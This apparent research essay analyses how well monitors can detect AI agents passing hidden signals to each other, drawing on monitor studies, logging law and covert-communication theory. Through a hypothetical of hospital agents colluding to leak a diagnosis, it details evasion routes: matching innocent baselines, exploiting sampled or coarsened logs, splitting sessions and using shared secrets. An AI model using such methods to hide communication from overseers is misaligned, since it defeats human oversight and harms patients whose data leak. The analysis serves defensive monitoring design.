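Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much of the available evidence language models use. In the experiment, an assistant serves several customers from shared software, and a monitor reads a transcript in which the assistant states a personal detail. The monitor must decide whether the detail belongs to the customer who asked or has leaked from someone else. Xu built the transcripts so that the total variation distance between clean and leaking ones is known, which determines the best possible accuracy.

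When the total variation was zero, nine language models all scored about 50%, the best possible score. When it was 1, every leak was a value of an obviously wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these leaks, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Adding a sentence to the instructions asking whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%, but had no effect when the total variation was zero.

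The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best. Newer models may use the evidence better, but the 50% limit at zero total variation applies to any model.

Xu's analysis shows how a summary could help. A monitor makes errors partly because evidence is missing from the log and partly because it fails to use evidence that is there. Summarising can only increase the first kind of error, but it may reduce the second by more. Suppose a full transcript would allow 90% accuracy but the monitor reaches only 60%, while a summary would allow 75% and the monitor reaches 70%. The hospital would then catch more with the summary.

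In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) divide the unused evidence further for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A monitor may misread how the reasoning relates to what the model will do (the information gap), or understand this but misjudge whether the behaviour is bad (elicitation error). They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem at present, because current models aren't good at hiding information in their reasoning. If a model did hide information there, the information gap could become the larger problem. The remedy that follows from their analysis is to have the model monitor itself, since it would interpret the reasoning the same way in both roles. But a model suspected of covert signalling might not be a trustworthy monitor of itself.

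Monitors find the relevant log entries less often in longer sessions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The monitors received the record up to just before the objection and had to identify the decision that needed checking, along with the log entries that showed it. On average, three models pointed to at least one correct entry in 66.7% of the shortest third of sessions and 42.2% of the longest third.

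Sun and colleagues also tested a program that regroups the log by task, marks what was requested, done and answered at each step, and links every item to its source. This raised the hit rate in the longest sessions to 53.0%. Over all 100 sessions, the hit rate rose for each of the eight models tested, by 3 to 12 percentage points. The program uses fixed rules and keeps the original text of each entry, so it makes the log easier for the monitor to read with little or no loss of evidence. However, one model located more of the evidence but described the decisions slightly less accurately.

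Fixed rules can also do part of the judging. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 tasks, 86 of which forbade certain actions. Their full method combined a language model judge with simple programs that checked the agents' tool calls and the audit logs against the lists of forbidden actions. A language model judging alone missed 44% of the safety violations that the full method detected.

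More material doesn't necessarily help a monitor that uses it poorly. Xu cites a result by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) on attacks spread across many code changes. Monitors that only received more history were still easy to evade, but adding one that tracked suspicious links between changes cut the evasion rate from 93% to 47%.

### Summaries for the monitor

Anthropic has used summaries to monitor its models since it began letting them operate computers in October 2024. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the method in February 2025. It has three steps:

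1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred.
2. A language model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a rating of possible harm and references to typical interactions.
3. If a human reviewer agrees that the report looks worrying, the reviewer reads the cited originals and a random sample of others.

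The method is meant to detect harms that no single interaction reveals. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and you can only distinguish them by the pattern across interactions. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't specifically covered such attempts.

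Anthropic's reviewers compared summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. These rates are good for that purpose, but they are weak evidence that summaries preserve covert signals, because the reviewers asked whether a summary captured the important aspects of an interaction. A signal in the wording of an appointment offer depends on details that nobody considers important, so reviewers would correctly rate a summary complete even if it left them out.

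*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the same method from outside the company. It gave agents malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and asked language models to spot them. Step-by-step monitoring usually caught between 65% and 85% of these tasks. With hierarchical summaries, two monitors caught more of the malicious tasks carried out by one agent, and the newer monitor improved more. The success rate counts only malicious tasks, and a monitor can always raise it by flagging more often, so it doesn't show whether the summaries also led to more innocent agents being flagged.

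None of these experiments involved a hidden signal. Anyone who read the right passage carefully could see the violations, bad decisions and malicious tasks, and a summary helps most in that situation. A signal in the wording may not be visible in any single passage, because the evidence is a small shift in frequencies across thousands of messages that each look innocent when read alone.

The attention problem also applies mainly to monitors that read. A program can count the morning offers in 100,000 bookings in well under a second. The hospital can therefore use summaries to decide what people should read, and run statistical tests on the full text, provided it stores the full text before summarising it. If the log stores only summaries, reviewers can't go back to the originals and the tests can't count the offers.

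### Evidence that was never in the messages

Even a complete log of messages may not be enough. To catch the agent whose evenly split slots match the diagnosis perfectly, the monitor has to compare the messages with the patient records. The receiver, the booking agent, never had those records, so their absence from the log isn't log loss in the sense used here.

In the version of Xu's experiments where clean and leaking transcripts had the same distribution, monitors scored 50.5%. When Xu gave six of them the customer's true details and told them to compare, they scored 100%. With the same details but no instruction to compare, they scored 68.2%.

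A monitor can also gather evidence by rerunning the system. Xu repeated the customer's request with different data belonging to the other customers and asked the monitor whether the answer had changed. With a rule for comparing the answers, accuracy was 90.0%. When monitors had to predict the second answer without a rerun, they scored 50.4%, and their predictions matched the real answer 1.2% of the time. The hospital could similarly rerun the records agent on the same appointment with the diagnosis reversed and compare the two offers. This would take many reruns if the agent words its messages differently each time, and an agent that recognised the test could behave well during it.

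The coarsening problem also arises in choosing what to compare. When Xu's monitors compared only the detail the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers, because harmless wording changes between runs counted as differences.

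### What agent logs keep

A hospital's access to this evidence depends partly on the defaults of the software it buys. By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out message text and the contents of tool calls. According to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), LangSmith, a popular commercial tool for tracing agents, records the input and output of every model call, along with its duration and token count, and lets developers group sessions with tags. Two hospitals with identical agents could therefore hold very different logs. A hospital with LangSmith's records could count slot offers and compare wording, while one with OpenTelemetry's defaults would know only that messages of a certain length had gone out.

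Tool calls are easier for the hospital to capture than anything that happens inside the model. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes how the model requests each action in a structured block that names the tool, and the customer's own software then carries it out. The customer can therefore store the request and the result without the developer's help. Actions also leave traces in other systems. Ye and colleagues collected three separate records of each run: the agent's own trace, the audit logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of the files and data it left behind. The last two don't depend on the agent's account of its work. In the booking example, even if the log of the agents' conversation were empty, the clinic's calendar would show which slot they reserved, though not how they had worded the offer.

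The model's written reasoning is the most restricted part of the log. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, includes a check of developers' documentation from May 2026. Anthropic could return the full reasoning, a model-written summary, or nothing, and the default for its Fable and Mythos models was nothing. OpenAI provided only summaries and a count of the hidden reasoning tokens. A hospital using these models may therefore lack text that the developer has, and it is even less likely to see the reasoning of an outside company's booking agent.

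An agent's reasoning can help a monitor catch malicious tasks. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* tested four monitors on nine agents, with and without the agents' reasoning and the task instruction. In 31 of the 36 combinations, the monitor caught fewer malicious tasks without this information. One monitor's detection rate for GPT-4o fell from 82.7% to 45.9%. The comparison is imperfect because the tests without reasoning left out tasks that the agent had refused immediately. The drop makes sense because the same commands can serve harmless or malicious purposes. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that copies a folder of pictures might be making a backup or preparing to steal them.

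But an agent's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In another case, an agent overloaded a computer's processor and then shut the machine down. The monitor recognised the harm from the commands alone, but mistook the episode for a routine stress test when the reasoning was included. An ideal monitor would never do worse with more evidence, so this is another form of the attention problem.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

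The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets minimum requirements for logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, but probably not an ordinary appointment-booking agent.

Three articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use.
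- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.
- Article 26 places the same minimum on the deployer, the organisation using the system, for the logs under its control.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

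The Act specifies what the logs are for but leaves most of their contents open. It lists specific contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end time of each use and the input data that led to a match. For other systems, Article 12 doesn't mention message text, reasoning or tool arguments. A provider could plausibly comply by logging events and errors without any wording, but such a log would be of little use for detecting covert signals.

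Six months may also be too short for a monitor that relies on sampling. If the hospital makes 100 bookings a day and keeps 1% of messages at random, it would take almost two years to collect the seven complete pairs needed to expose the agent whose choices always match. A log that deletes entries after six months would hold about two such pairs at any time. The hospital could keep a running count of matches and mismatches after deleting the messages, which takes almost no space and holds far less personal data. But it would have to know in advance which choices to count. With the stored text, a monitor can test for a pattern nobody had thought of when the messages were sent.

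## Noise on both sides and the limits of hidden communication

If the hospital paraphrases messages between the agents and also thins out its log, it weakens both any hidden signal and the evidence of it. To see which loss matters more, we need to know how much the agents can communicate without being detected. Information theorists have answered this question for radio, where a transmitter tries to reach a receiver while a monitor tries to detect the transmission. Both the receiver and the monitor hear noise.

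*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved the square-root law, under which the amount of information the sender can hide in $n$ messages grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The total can therefore keep growing, but the amount per message tends to zero. If the sender tries to hide more than the law allows, then as $n$ grows, either the monitor becomes almost certain to notice or the receiver can no longer decode reliably, however long a secret the sender and receiver share.

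### Why the total grows with a square root

Suppose records agents that aren't signalling covertly always send the same standard confirmation, and a paraphraser randomly changes 8.3% of these to a second form. In 10,000 confirmations, the monitor expects about 830 of the second form, and chance typically moves the count up or down by about 28, so the monitor wouldn't notice a few extra ones from a covert sender. In a million confirmations, chance typically moves the count by about 276. The sender can therefore hide only ten times as many additions in a hundred times as many messages.

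The same result follows from relative entropy. Let $\mu$ be the share of messages in which the sender deviates from innocent behaviour. For small $\mu$, the receiver's information per message grows in proportion to $\mu$, but the monitor's evidence per message grows in proportion to $\mu^2$, because relative entropy is flat near its minimum, where the distributions match. To keep the total evidence over $n$ messages, $n\mu^2$, below a fixed limit, the sender has to shrink $\mu$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The total information, proportional to $n\mu$, then grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

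Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, extended the law to a broad class of channels and worked out the exact constants. Bloch derived the minimum length of the secret the pair must share, according to Wang (2016), *Optimal Throughput for Covert Communication Over a Classical-Quantum Channel*.

Researchers who hide messages in images and other files had already found a similar law. As Bash and colleagues explain, a sender can safely change about $\sqrt{n}$ of a file's $n$ symbols and hide on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ bits. The extra $\log n$ appears because the receiver gets the file without noise. Increasing the file from 10,000 symbols to a million multiplies the number of hidden bits by about 15, compared with 10 for radio.

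Noise protects the sender only if it can produce the same observations as the sender's deviations. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing can be hidden over an erasure channel, which either delivers a symbol intact or deletes it. A log that keeps a sample of messages word for word is an erasure channel. If innocent agents never use a certain phrase and the log keeps 1% of messages, each use of the phrase as a covert signal has a 1% chance of exposing the agents who use it. Ten uses carry a risk of almost 10%, however many ordinary messages surround them.

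### The Gaussian case

*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) derives a simple formula for the hidden total when the noise follows a bell curve, with separate noise for the receiver and the monitor. Each message is a number. The signal has variance $S$, the receiver's noise $\sigma_R^2$, and the monitor's noise $\sigma_M^2$. The total relative entropy can be at most $\delta$ nats.

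1. Without a signal, the monitor's readings have variance $\sigma_M^2$. With one, they have variance $\sigma_M^2 + S$. Writing $r$ for $S/\sigma_M^2$, the relative entropy per message is $\tfrac{1}{2}(r - \ln(1+r))$, or about $r^2/4$ when the signal is weak.
2. Over $n$ independent messages this adds up to $nr^2/4$. Setting it equal to $\delta$ gives $r = 2\sqrt{\delta/n}$, so the strongest signal the sender can afford is $S = 2\sigma_M^2\sqrt{\delta/n}$.
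3. The receiver learns at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + S/\sigma_R^2)$ nats per message, which is about $S/(2\sigma_R^2)$ for a weak signal.
4. Substituting $S$ and multiplying by $n$ gives the total:

$$\text{hidden information} \approx \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_R^2}\sqrt{n\delta}\ \text{nats}$$

Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, no other way of signalling beats this total in the long run. (They measure relative entropy as $D(Q\|P)$, the reverse of the order used earlier, but for signals this weak the two are almost equal.)

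With 10,000 messages, $\delta = 0.02$ and equal noise, the formula gives 14.1 nats, or about 20 bits. The signal's variance is then 0.28% of the noise variance. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 1.7% of such pairs, the same detection rate as for the agent that offered the morning slot 51% of the time over 100 bookings.

Doubling only the monitor's noise raises the total from 20 to about 41 bits, because the sender can use a signal twice as strong without becoming easier to detect. Doubling only the receiver's noise cuts the total to 10, because the same signal conveys half as much information. If both double, the two effects cancel and the total stays at 20.

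The formula is a long-run approximation, and at 10,000 messages it gives too high a total. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (Yu, Wei and Luo, 2020) shows that the next term grows with $n^{1/4}$, so its share of the total shrinks as $n$ increases. At 10,000 messages that term is still large. If the receiver accepts a 5% chance of error in decoding the whole hidden message, the pair can count on about 12 of the 20 bits.

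For the monitor's noise in the formula, Ahmadi and colleagues count only the variation left after the monitor subtracts everything it can predict from public information. In the booking example, a monitor with the clinic's calendar could explain many slot offers that would otherwise look random, which leaves the sender less room to hide a signal.

The amount of information the sender can hide also depends on how evenly the monitor's noise is spread over the log. When the variance of that noise differs between messages and the sender knows where it is high, the total depends on the root mean square of the variances, which is larger than their average. Suppose the receiver's noise has variance 1 throughout, while the monitor's has variance 10 for one message in ten and 1 for the rest. The sender can then hide about 67 bits in total, compared with 39 if the same amount of noise were spread evenly.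 A log that is good on average but very poor for one type of message therefore allows more hidden communication than its average noise suggests.

### Noise that both of them see

Paraphrasing every message before delivery and logging the delivered text gives the receiver and the monitor exactly the same noise. For Gaussian noise, Wang and colleagues prove that the sender can then hide a total of $\sqrt{n\delta}$ nats, regardless of the noise power. More noise makes a signal harder for the receiver to decode, but it also lets the sender use a stronger signal without becoming easier to detect, and the two effects cancel for large $n$.

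The cancellation isn't exact for other kinds of noise. Wang and colleagues also analysed a channel that flips yes-or-no messages, where innocent senders always send "no" and the receiver and the monitor see the same flips. The table applies their formula to 10,000 messages with $\delta = 0.02$ and compares the result with what the channel could carry without a monitor.

| Share of messages flipped | Hidden total (bits) | Total with no monitor (bits) |
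|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 9,900 |
| 1% | 13 | 9,200 |
| 8.3% | 19 | 5,900 |
| 25% | 14 | 1,900 |
| 45% | 3 | 72 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The total amount of information the agents can hide peaks when noise flips about one message in twelve. With fewer flips, both the receiver and the monitor can easily read each deviation, so the sender has to deviate very rarely. Raising the flip rate from 0.1% to 8.3% cuts the channel's ordinary capacity by 40% but triples the amount the agents can hide. Light paraphrasing could therefore let agents hide more from a hospital that relies on detection. Thorough paraphrasing still helps, because the amount they can hide falls to zero as the flip rate approaches one half.

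When the receiver and the monitor start with unequal noise, adding the same variance $a$ to both moves the ratio towards one:

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2 + a}{\sigma_R^2 + a} \to 1 \quad \text{as } a \text{ grows}$$

Adding equal noise to the receiver and the monitor reduces how much a pair of AI systems can hide if the receiver started with less noise than the monitor, and increases it if the receiver started with more. Suppose the receiver's noise has variance 1 and the monitor's has variance 4. The pair can hide 82 bits in 10,000 messages, but adding 4 to both variances cuts this to 33. If the starting variances are swapped, the pair can hide only 5 bits, and the same addition raises this to 13. Paraphrasing every message adds noise to both sides, so it can help a hospital with a poor log limit hidden communication but may have the opposite effect if the log is excellent.

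### When the agents need a shared secret

If the monitor reads exactly what the receiver reads and knows the agents' method, it can try to decode the messages just as the receiver does, and it detects the hidden communication when the result makes sense. Wang and colleagues therefore note that hiding is impossible in this situation unless the agents share a secret the monitor lacks.

The secret's length needs to grow only with $\sqrt{n}$, like that of the hidden message, according to the survey *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). If the receiver gets a less noisy signal than the monitor, the pair needs no secret, because the monitor's noise stops it from decoding what the receiver can.

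For AI agents, the secret could be anything that both know and the monitor doesn't, such as an earlier conversation missing from the log. Two copies of the same model share a lot without communicating, but what they share isn't secret from a monitor that can also run the model.

Log loss therefore raises the amount the agents can hide, and it can remove their need for a secret.

### Four places to put the noise

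The hospital can choose where the rewriting happens and which version it stores. In the table, the receiver and the monitor each start with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and each added source of noise increases the variance by 1. The totals are for 10,000 messages with $\delta = 0.02$.

| Layout | Receiver's variance | Monitor's variance | Hidden total (bits) | Secret needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
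| No added noise | 1 | 1 | 20 | Yes |
| Path only: the log keeps the delivered text | 2 | 2 | 20 | Yes |
| Log only: the receiver gets the original | 1 | 2 | 41 | No |
| Both: the log degrades the delivered text again | 2 | 3 | 31 | No |
| Rewritten delivery, original kept in the log | 2 | 1 | 10 | Yes |

The last layout is the best for the hospital. It needs the same paraphraser as the path-only layout, but the log stores each message before the paraphraser changes it. Keeping the delivered version as well helps the hospital work out what the booking agent knew, but it adds no evidence about the sender if the paraphraser works only from the original.

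Noise in the log alone is the worst arrangement for the monitor. A company can easily end up with it by accident, because shortening the log to save storage or protect privacy leaves the messages unchanged.

The ranking depends on how much noise each side has. If the path were very noisy and the log only slightly noisier, the ratio would return close to one. If innocent agents' messages don't vary, for instance because they fill in a fixed template, a monitor with the originals faces no noise, and Bash and colleagues note that hiding is then impossible.

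The formula also applies to sampling, provided that innocent messages vary naturally and the evidence is independent from message to message. By the partial-log bound, a log that keeps 1% of the messages keeps 1% of the evidence, so the agents can let the full record contain 2 nats of evidence instead of 0.02. The total they can hide rises tenfold, from 20 bits to about 204, but it still grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

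These figures cover only noise that randomises. Coarsening can do more damage to the log, because it can remove the square root altogether.

### When a steady rate is possible

The square-root law fails when the sender can keep signalling at the same rate without evidence of the signalling accumulating. The total amount of hidden information then grows in proportion to the number of messages.

The sender can communicate more without detection if the monitor doesn't know how noisy innocent traffic should be. Suppose the variance of innocent noise can rise up to 5% above its usual level, and the monitor can't tell the current level. On an ordinary day, the sender can add a Gaussian signal with 5% of the noise's variance, and the result looks exactly like innocent traffic on a noisy day. If the receiver and monitor have the same ordinary noise, the receiver gets 0.035 bits per message. That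 gives 352 bits in 10,000 messages, compared with 20 when the monitor knows the noise level, and 35,200 bits in a million messages, compared with 204. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem for that reason.

A third party can create the same uncertainty by transmitting noise. Yan and colleagues report that a jammer makes hidden communication possible at a steady rate, but that over an unlimited number of messages its power must vary to help. For the hospital, a paraphraser whose settings change without being recorded could act as an unintentional jammer. Storing the version and settings used for each message would remove this uncertainty with almost no overhead.

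A steady rate may also be possible when the sender knows something about the noise that the monitor doesn't. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026), a survey of such results, explains that knowing the channel's state lets a sender produce a wider range of distributions at the monitor, which may include the innocent one. An agent that could predict the paraphraser's random choices would have this advantage, so the hospital has a second reason to use random numbers that the agents can't guess.

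Secret timing helps the agents less. In *Bounds on Covert Capacity with Sub-Exponential Random Slot Selection* (Wang, Arumugam and Bloch, 2024), the sender transmits in only one of $L$ time slots, and the monitor doesn't know which. The total information the sender can hide grows with $\sqrt{n \ln L}$, where $n$ is the number of messages in the chosen slot. Going from 100 slots to 10,000 therefore raises the total by only about 40%.

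The law also fails if the sender can reproduce the innocent baseline exactly while conveying information. Wang and colleagues call the innocent symbol redundant when a mixture of other symbols gives the monitor the same distribution. In one of their examples, the monitor sees ones and zeros equally often when the transmitter is silent, and also when it sends its two signals equally often. The pair can then use the channel's full ordinary capacity while staying hidden.

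Coarse logs make this kind of matching easier. Suppose the log keeps one yes-or-no entry per message, and the innocent message produces a "yes" 20% of the time. If two other messages produce a "yes" 10% and 30% of the time, an even mix of them also gives 20%, so the monitor can't tell the mix from the innocent message. If the innocent message's rate were 10% and the others' were 20% and 30%, no mix of the others could match it. ZivariFard and colleagues prove that matching is possible exactly when the innocent message's rate lies between the lowest and highest rates of the others.

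They also coarsen the Gaussian channel, so that the receiver and the monitor see only whether each reading exceeds a threshold. With a signal whose average power is five times the noise, they find a steady hidden rate of at least 0.607 bits per message, or about 6,000 bits in 10,000 messages. The uncoarsened channel obeys the square-root law and would allow about 20 bits over the same number of messages at $\delta = 0.02$. A monitor that could see the actual readings would notice such a strong signal almost immediately.

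A steady rate needs a shared secret in only some of these cases. ZivariFard and colleagues show that, on channels where the sender can match the baseline, each message needs a secret as large as the monitor's information advantage over the receiver. If the receiver has the clearer view, no secret is needed. Several of the earlier results for uncertain noise and jammers assume that the pair can share unlimited secret information.

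Poor record-keeping can also break the square-root law, even when all of the law's assumptions about noise hold. The limit $\delta$ applies to everything the monitor examines together, and Wang notes that the agents can use a code only once, because repeated transmissions eventually expose them. But if the monitor treats every session of 100 messages as coming from a new agent, the agents can use 0.02 nats in each session and hide about 2 bits each time. Over 100 sessions they can hide 204 bits, ten times the total for 10,000 linked messages, and the total keeps growing in proportion to the number of sessions. Deleting the log every six months has a similar effect unless the monitor keeps running totals.

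### From radio to language

All of these proofs are about channels with precisely defined statistics, and agents' messages differ from such channels in several ways.

The assumption that the noise is Gaussian matters least. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) extends the square-root limit to a wide range of noise distributions. For exponential noise, the bound on the total number of hidden bits is 1.41 times the Gaussian value, or 29 bits instead of 20 in the standard example. Nothing can be hidden under uniform noise, which never leaves a fixed range.

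For text, variance has no obvious meaning, but Wang's general formula does without it. If the sender has one kind of innocent message and one kind of deviation, the hidden total is about

$$\sqrt{n\delta}\;\frac{D(R_1\|R_0)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2(M_1\|M_0)}}, \qquad \chi^2(M_1\|M_0) = \sum_m \frac{(M_1(m)-M_0(m))^2}{M_0(m)}$$

Here $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the distributions of what the receiver gets after an innocent message and after a deviation, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the corresponding distributions for the monitor. The numerator measures how well the receiver can tell a deviation from an innocent message, and the denominator measures how well the monitor can. A hospital could in principle estimate both by sending test messages through its own paraphraser and logging software. But it would have to know which deviations to test, and it would need a great many samples for rare wordings.

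The assumption that noise is independent from one message to the next is a bigger problem. Bouette and colleagues don't assume that the noise follows a bell curve, but they still assume this independence. A paraphraser tends to make the same kinds of changes repeatedly, and its output often depends on the earlier conversation. Dependence that fades quickly may have little effect on the law, since Bash and colleagues report that the version for messages hidden in files also holds when each symbol depends on the one before.

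Slow drift is more serious. If the share of confirmations that the paraphraser changes varies between 8% and 9% over the months, the innocent count in a million messages can be anywhere from 80,000 to 90,000. With a constant rate, chance would move it by only a few hundred. With drift, the room for hidden additions grows in proportion to $n$, as it does when a monitor is unsure of the noise level.

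Drift is likely in practice, because companies update their models and patients' needs change. A monitor can correct only for changes it knows about. Uncertainty also affects the sender. Bash and colleagues show that a sender that can't put a lower limit on the monitor's noise has to hide less than the usual multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ to be sure of staying hidden.

The least realistic assumption for agents is that an innocent sender is silent. A radio transmitter that is switched off contributes nothing, so any transmission adds something to the noise. The records agent sends messages whether or not it is hiding anything, and most of the variation in them comes from the agent itself. Its even split between two equally good slots is a redundant baseline in Wang and colleagues' sense, so it can keep passing one bit per booking indefinitely. Wang, Arumugam and Bloch call hiding behind typical behaviour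 instead of silence "stealth", and note that the square-root law usually doesn't apply to it.

This lasts only if the sender matches the baseline exactly. The agent that offers the morning slot 51% of the time reaches a limit of 0.02 nats after 100 offers. By then it could have passed almost 100 bits, while the Gaussian square-root formula with equal noise would allow about 2.

We don't know whether language models can match a baseline this closely, and the answer probably differs between simply choosing a slot and wording a whole message. The sender in Pandey and colleagues' experiment didn't match it this closely. The best-informed monitor's score on single messages implies a relative entropy, from that monitor's position, of at least 0.05 nats per message, so one message would already have exceeded the limit of 0.02.

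The law also describes long runs of messages, whereas the agents here need to send only a single bit, the diagnosis. Suppose they limit the evidence they leave to 0.02 nats for one booking of five messages, with equal Gaussian noise on both sides and a shared secret. The booking agent would then guess the diagnosis correctly about 79% of the time, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch the pair in fewer than 2% of cases. If the agents did this for 1,000 patients, the evidence would add up to 20 nats, which is enough for almost certain detection, provided the log lets the monitor connect the bookings.

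## What paraphrasing and summarising leave in a message

The channel formulas treat each message as a number or a yes-or-no symbol, but a real appointment offer contains both facts, such as the clinic and the time, and the wording that expresses them. A paraphraser can remove a signal hidden in the wording but not one hidden in the choice of facts. Entropy measures how much information each can carry.

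### Content and wording

Write $F$ for the content of a message $M$. If every message has only one meaning, the entropy of the message splits into two parts:

$$H(M) = H(F) + H(M \mid F)$$

$H(F)$ is the entropy of the content, and $H(M \mid F)$ is the entropy of the wording once the content is fixed. If the records agent picks one of two equally good slots and one of 16 equally likely phrasings, the offer has 1 bit of content and 4 bits of wording.

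*A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) proves that the entropy of meanings never exceeds the entropy of the symbols that express them. In its example, six symbols express four meanings. The symbols have an entropy of 2.471 bits and the meanings 1.971, so the choice between synonyms accounts for the remaining half bit.

Treating synonyms as equal doesn't increase how much can be hidden either. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, model a sender that chooses only the meaning, while a fixed random process picks the words and the receiver reads only the meaning. They prove that the hiding capacity in this model is no higher than in the ordinary theory, as long as the comparison allows no extra tolerance for changes that preserve meaning.

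Whether a feature of a message counts as content or wording depends on the rewriter. The order of a list counts as content for a paraphraser that keeps it, but as wording for a program that sorts the list. $F$ therefore has to include everything the rewriter preserves, even if a reader wouldn't call it meaning.

### The bound from content entropy

Motwani and colleagues prove that under ideal paraphrasing, the hidden capacity is at most the entropy of the content. The proof is short:

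1. The model writes a message in two stages. It picks the facts $F$, then picks words $M$ that express them.
2. An ideal paraphraser replaces $M$ with a new message $Y$ whose wording has no connection to the original wording. $Y$ therefore depends on $M$ only through $F$.
3. Anything that $Y$ reveals about $M$ has to pass through $F$, so

$$I(M;Y) \le I(F;Y) \le H(F)$$

The paper treats the last step as obvious. It follows from the data-processing inequality and the definition of mutual information.

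The entropy of the content should be calculated for someone who knows the task but not the private fact. If the task determines which clinic the message names, the name can't carry a signal, however many clinics there are. If the sender also has to match innocent agents' habits exactly, it can use at most the entropy of their choices.

The theorem gives an upper bound that no one has achieved. Motwani and colleagues expect that agents could never reach it on average in practice, because language is ambiguous and practical methods of hiding information are imperfect. For example, "She has wings" might describe a bird or be a metaphor, so the receiver can't always work out which fact the sender chose. But the ambiguity argument is weaker for simple facts. "Tuesday at nine" is hard to misread, so a signal in the choice between two time slots could come close to its 1-bit limit.

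Real paraphrasers also fall short of the ideal, which works in the agents' favour. If some of the original wording influences the new wording, the bound becomes

$$I(M;Y) \le H(F) + I(M;Y \mid F)$$

The extra term is the amount of information about the original wording that survives paraphrasing. The theorem assumes it is zero, and only experiments can show how large it is for a particular paraphraser.

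### A report with three findings

Suppose the records agent also sends the booking agent a monthly report on missed appointments. The data determine the report's three findings, but the agent can list them in any order and illustrate them with any of four equally good cases. Innocent agents use every order and every case equally often.

The findings can appear in $3! = 6$ orders, which can carry $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits, and the four cases can carry another 2 bits. A paraphrase that keeps the order and the case leaves up to 4.58 bits, enough in principle for the diagnoses of four patients. A summary that sorts the findings by a fixed rule leaves up to 2 bits if it keeps the case and none if it doesn't.

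How much of the covert signal survives depends on how the summariser chooses what to keep. If it keeps the first two findings and sorts them, the reader can still tell which finding the sender put last. That carries up to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, even though the summary has lost one of the three findings and the original order of the other two. If the summariser instead picked the two findings by the number of patients affected, none of this information would survive.

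Honest agents' habits can also limit how much a covert sender can hide in the order of findings. If they always put the most serious of three findings first, only two orders look normal, so the order can carry 1 bit instead of 2.58.

### Four ways to rewrite the report

The hospital could paraphrase the report, summarise it, force it into a fixed format or have another agent write it again from the data.

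| Method | What it removes | Hidden bits left, at most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Wording | 4.58 | A model call for every message, and some errors |
| Summary with sorted findings | Wording and order | 2 | Lost detail, including rules |
| Fixed format with sorted findings and no case | Wording, order and case | 0 | Nothing outside the fields gets through |
| New report from the data | Everything the sender chose | 0 | A second agent with the same data and skill |

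The figure for paraphrasing assumes an ideal paraphraser, and the one for summarising assumes that the summary's wording doesn't depend on the original's.

Paraphrasing loses the least detail, but it adds a delay, and Motwani and colleagues warn that it often lowers task performance. The problem is worse if the rewriter also changes content, because the agents' histories then differ. If it moves an appointment from nine to ten, the records agent still has nine in its history, and later messages may contradict each other. The hospital could prevent this by showing the records agent the delivered message, but the agent would then also learn which of its choices survive rewriting.

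Summarising a long text takes a full model call, which adds seconds of delay according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026). The summary keeps what the summariser rates as important, which may differ from what the next agent needs.

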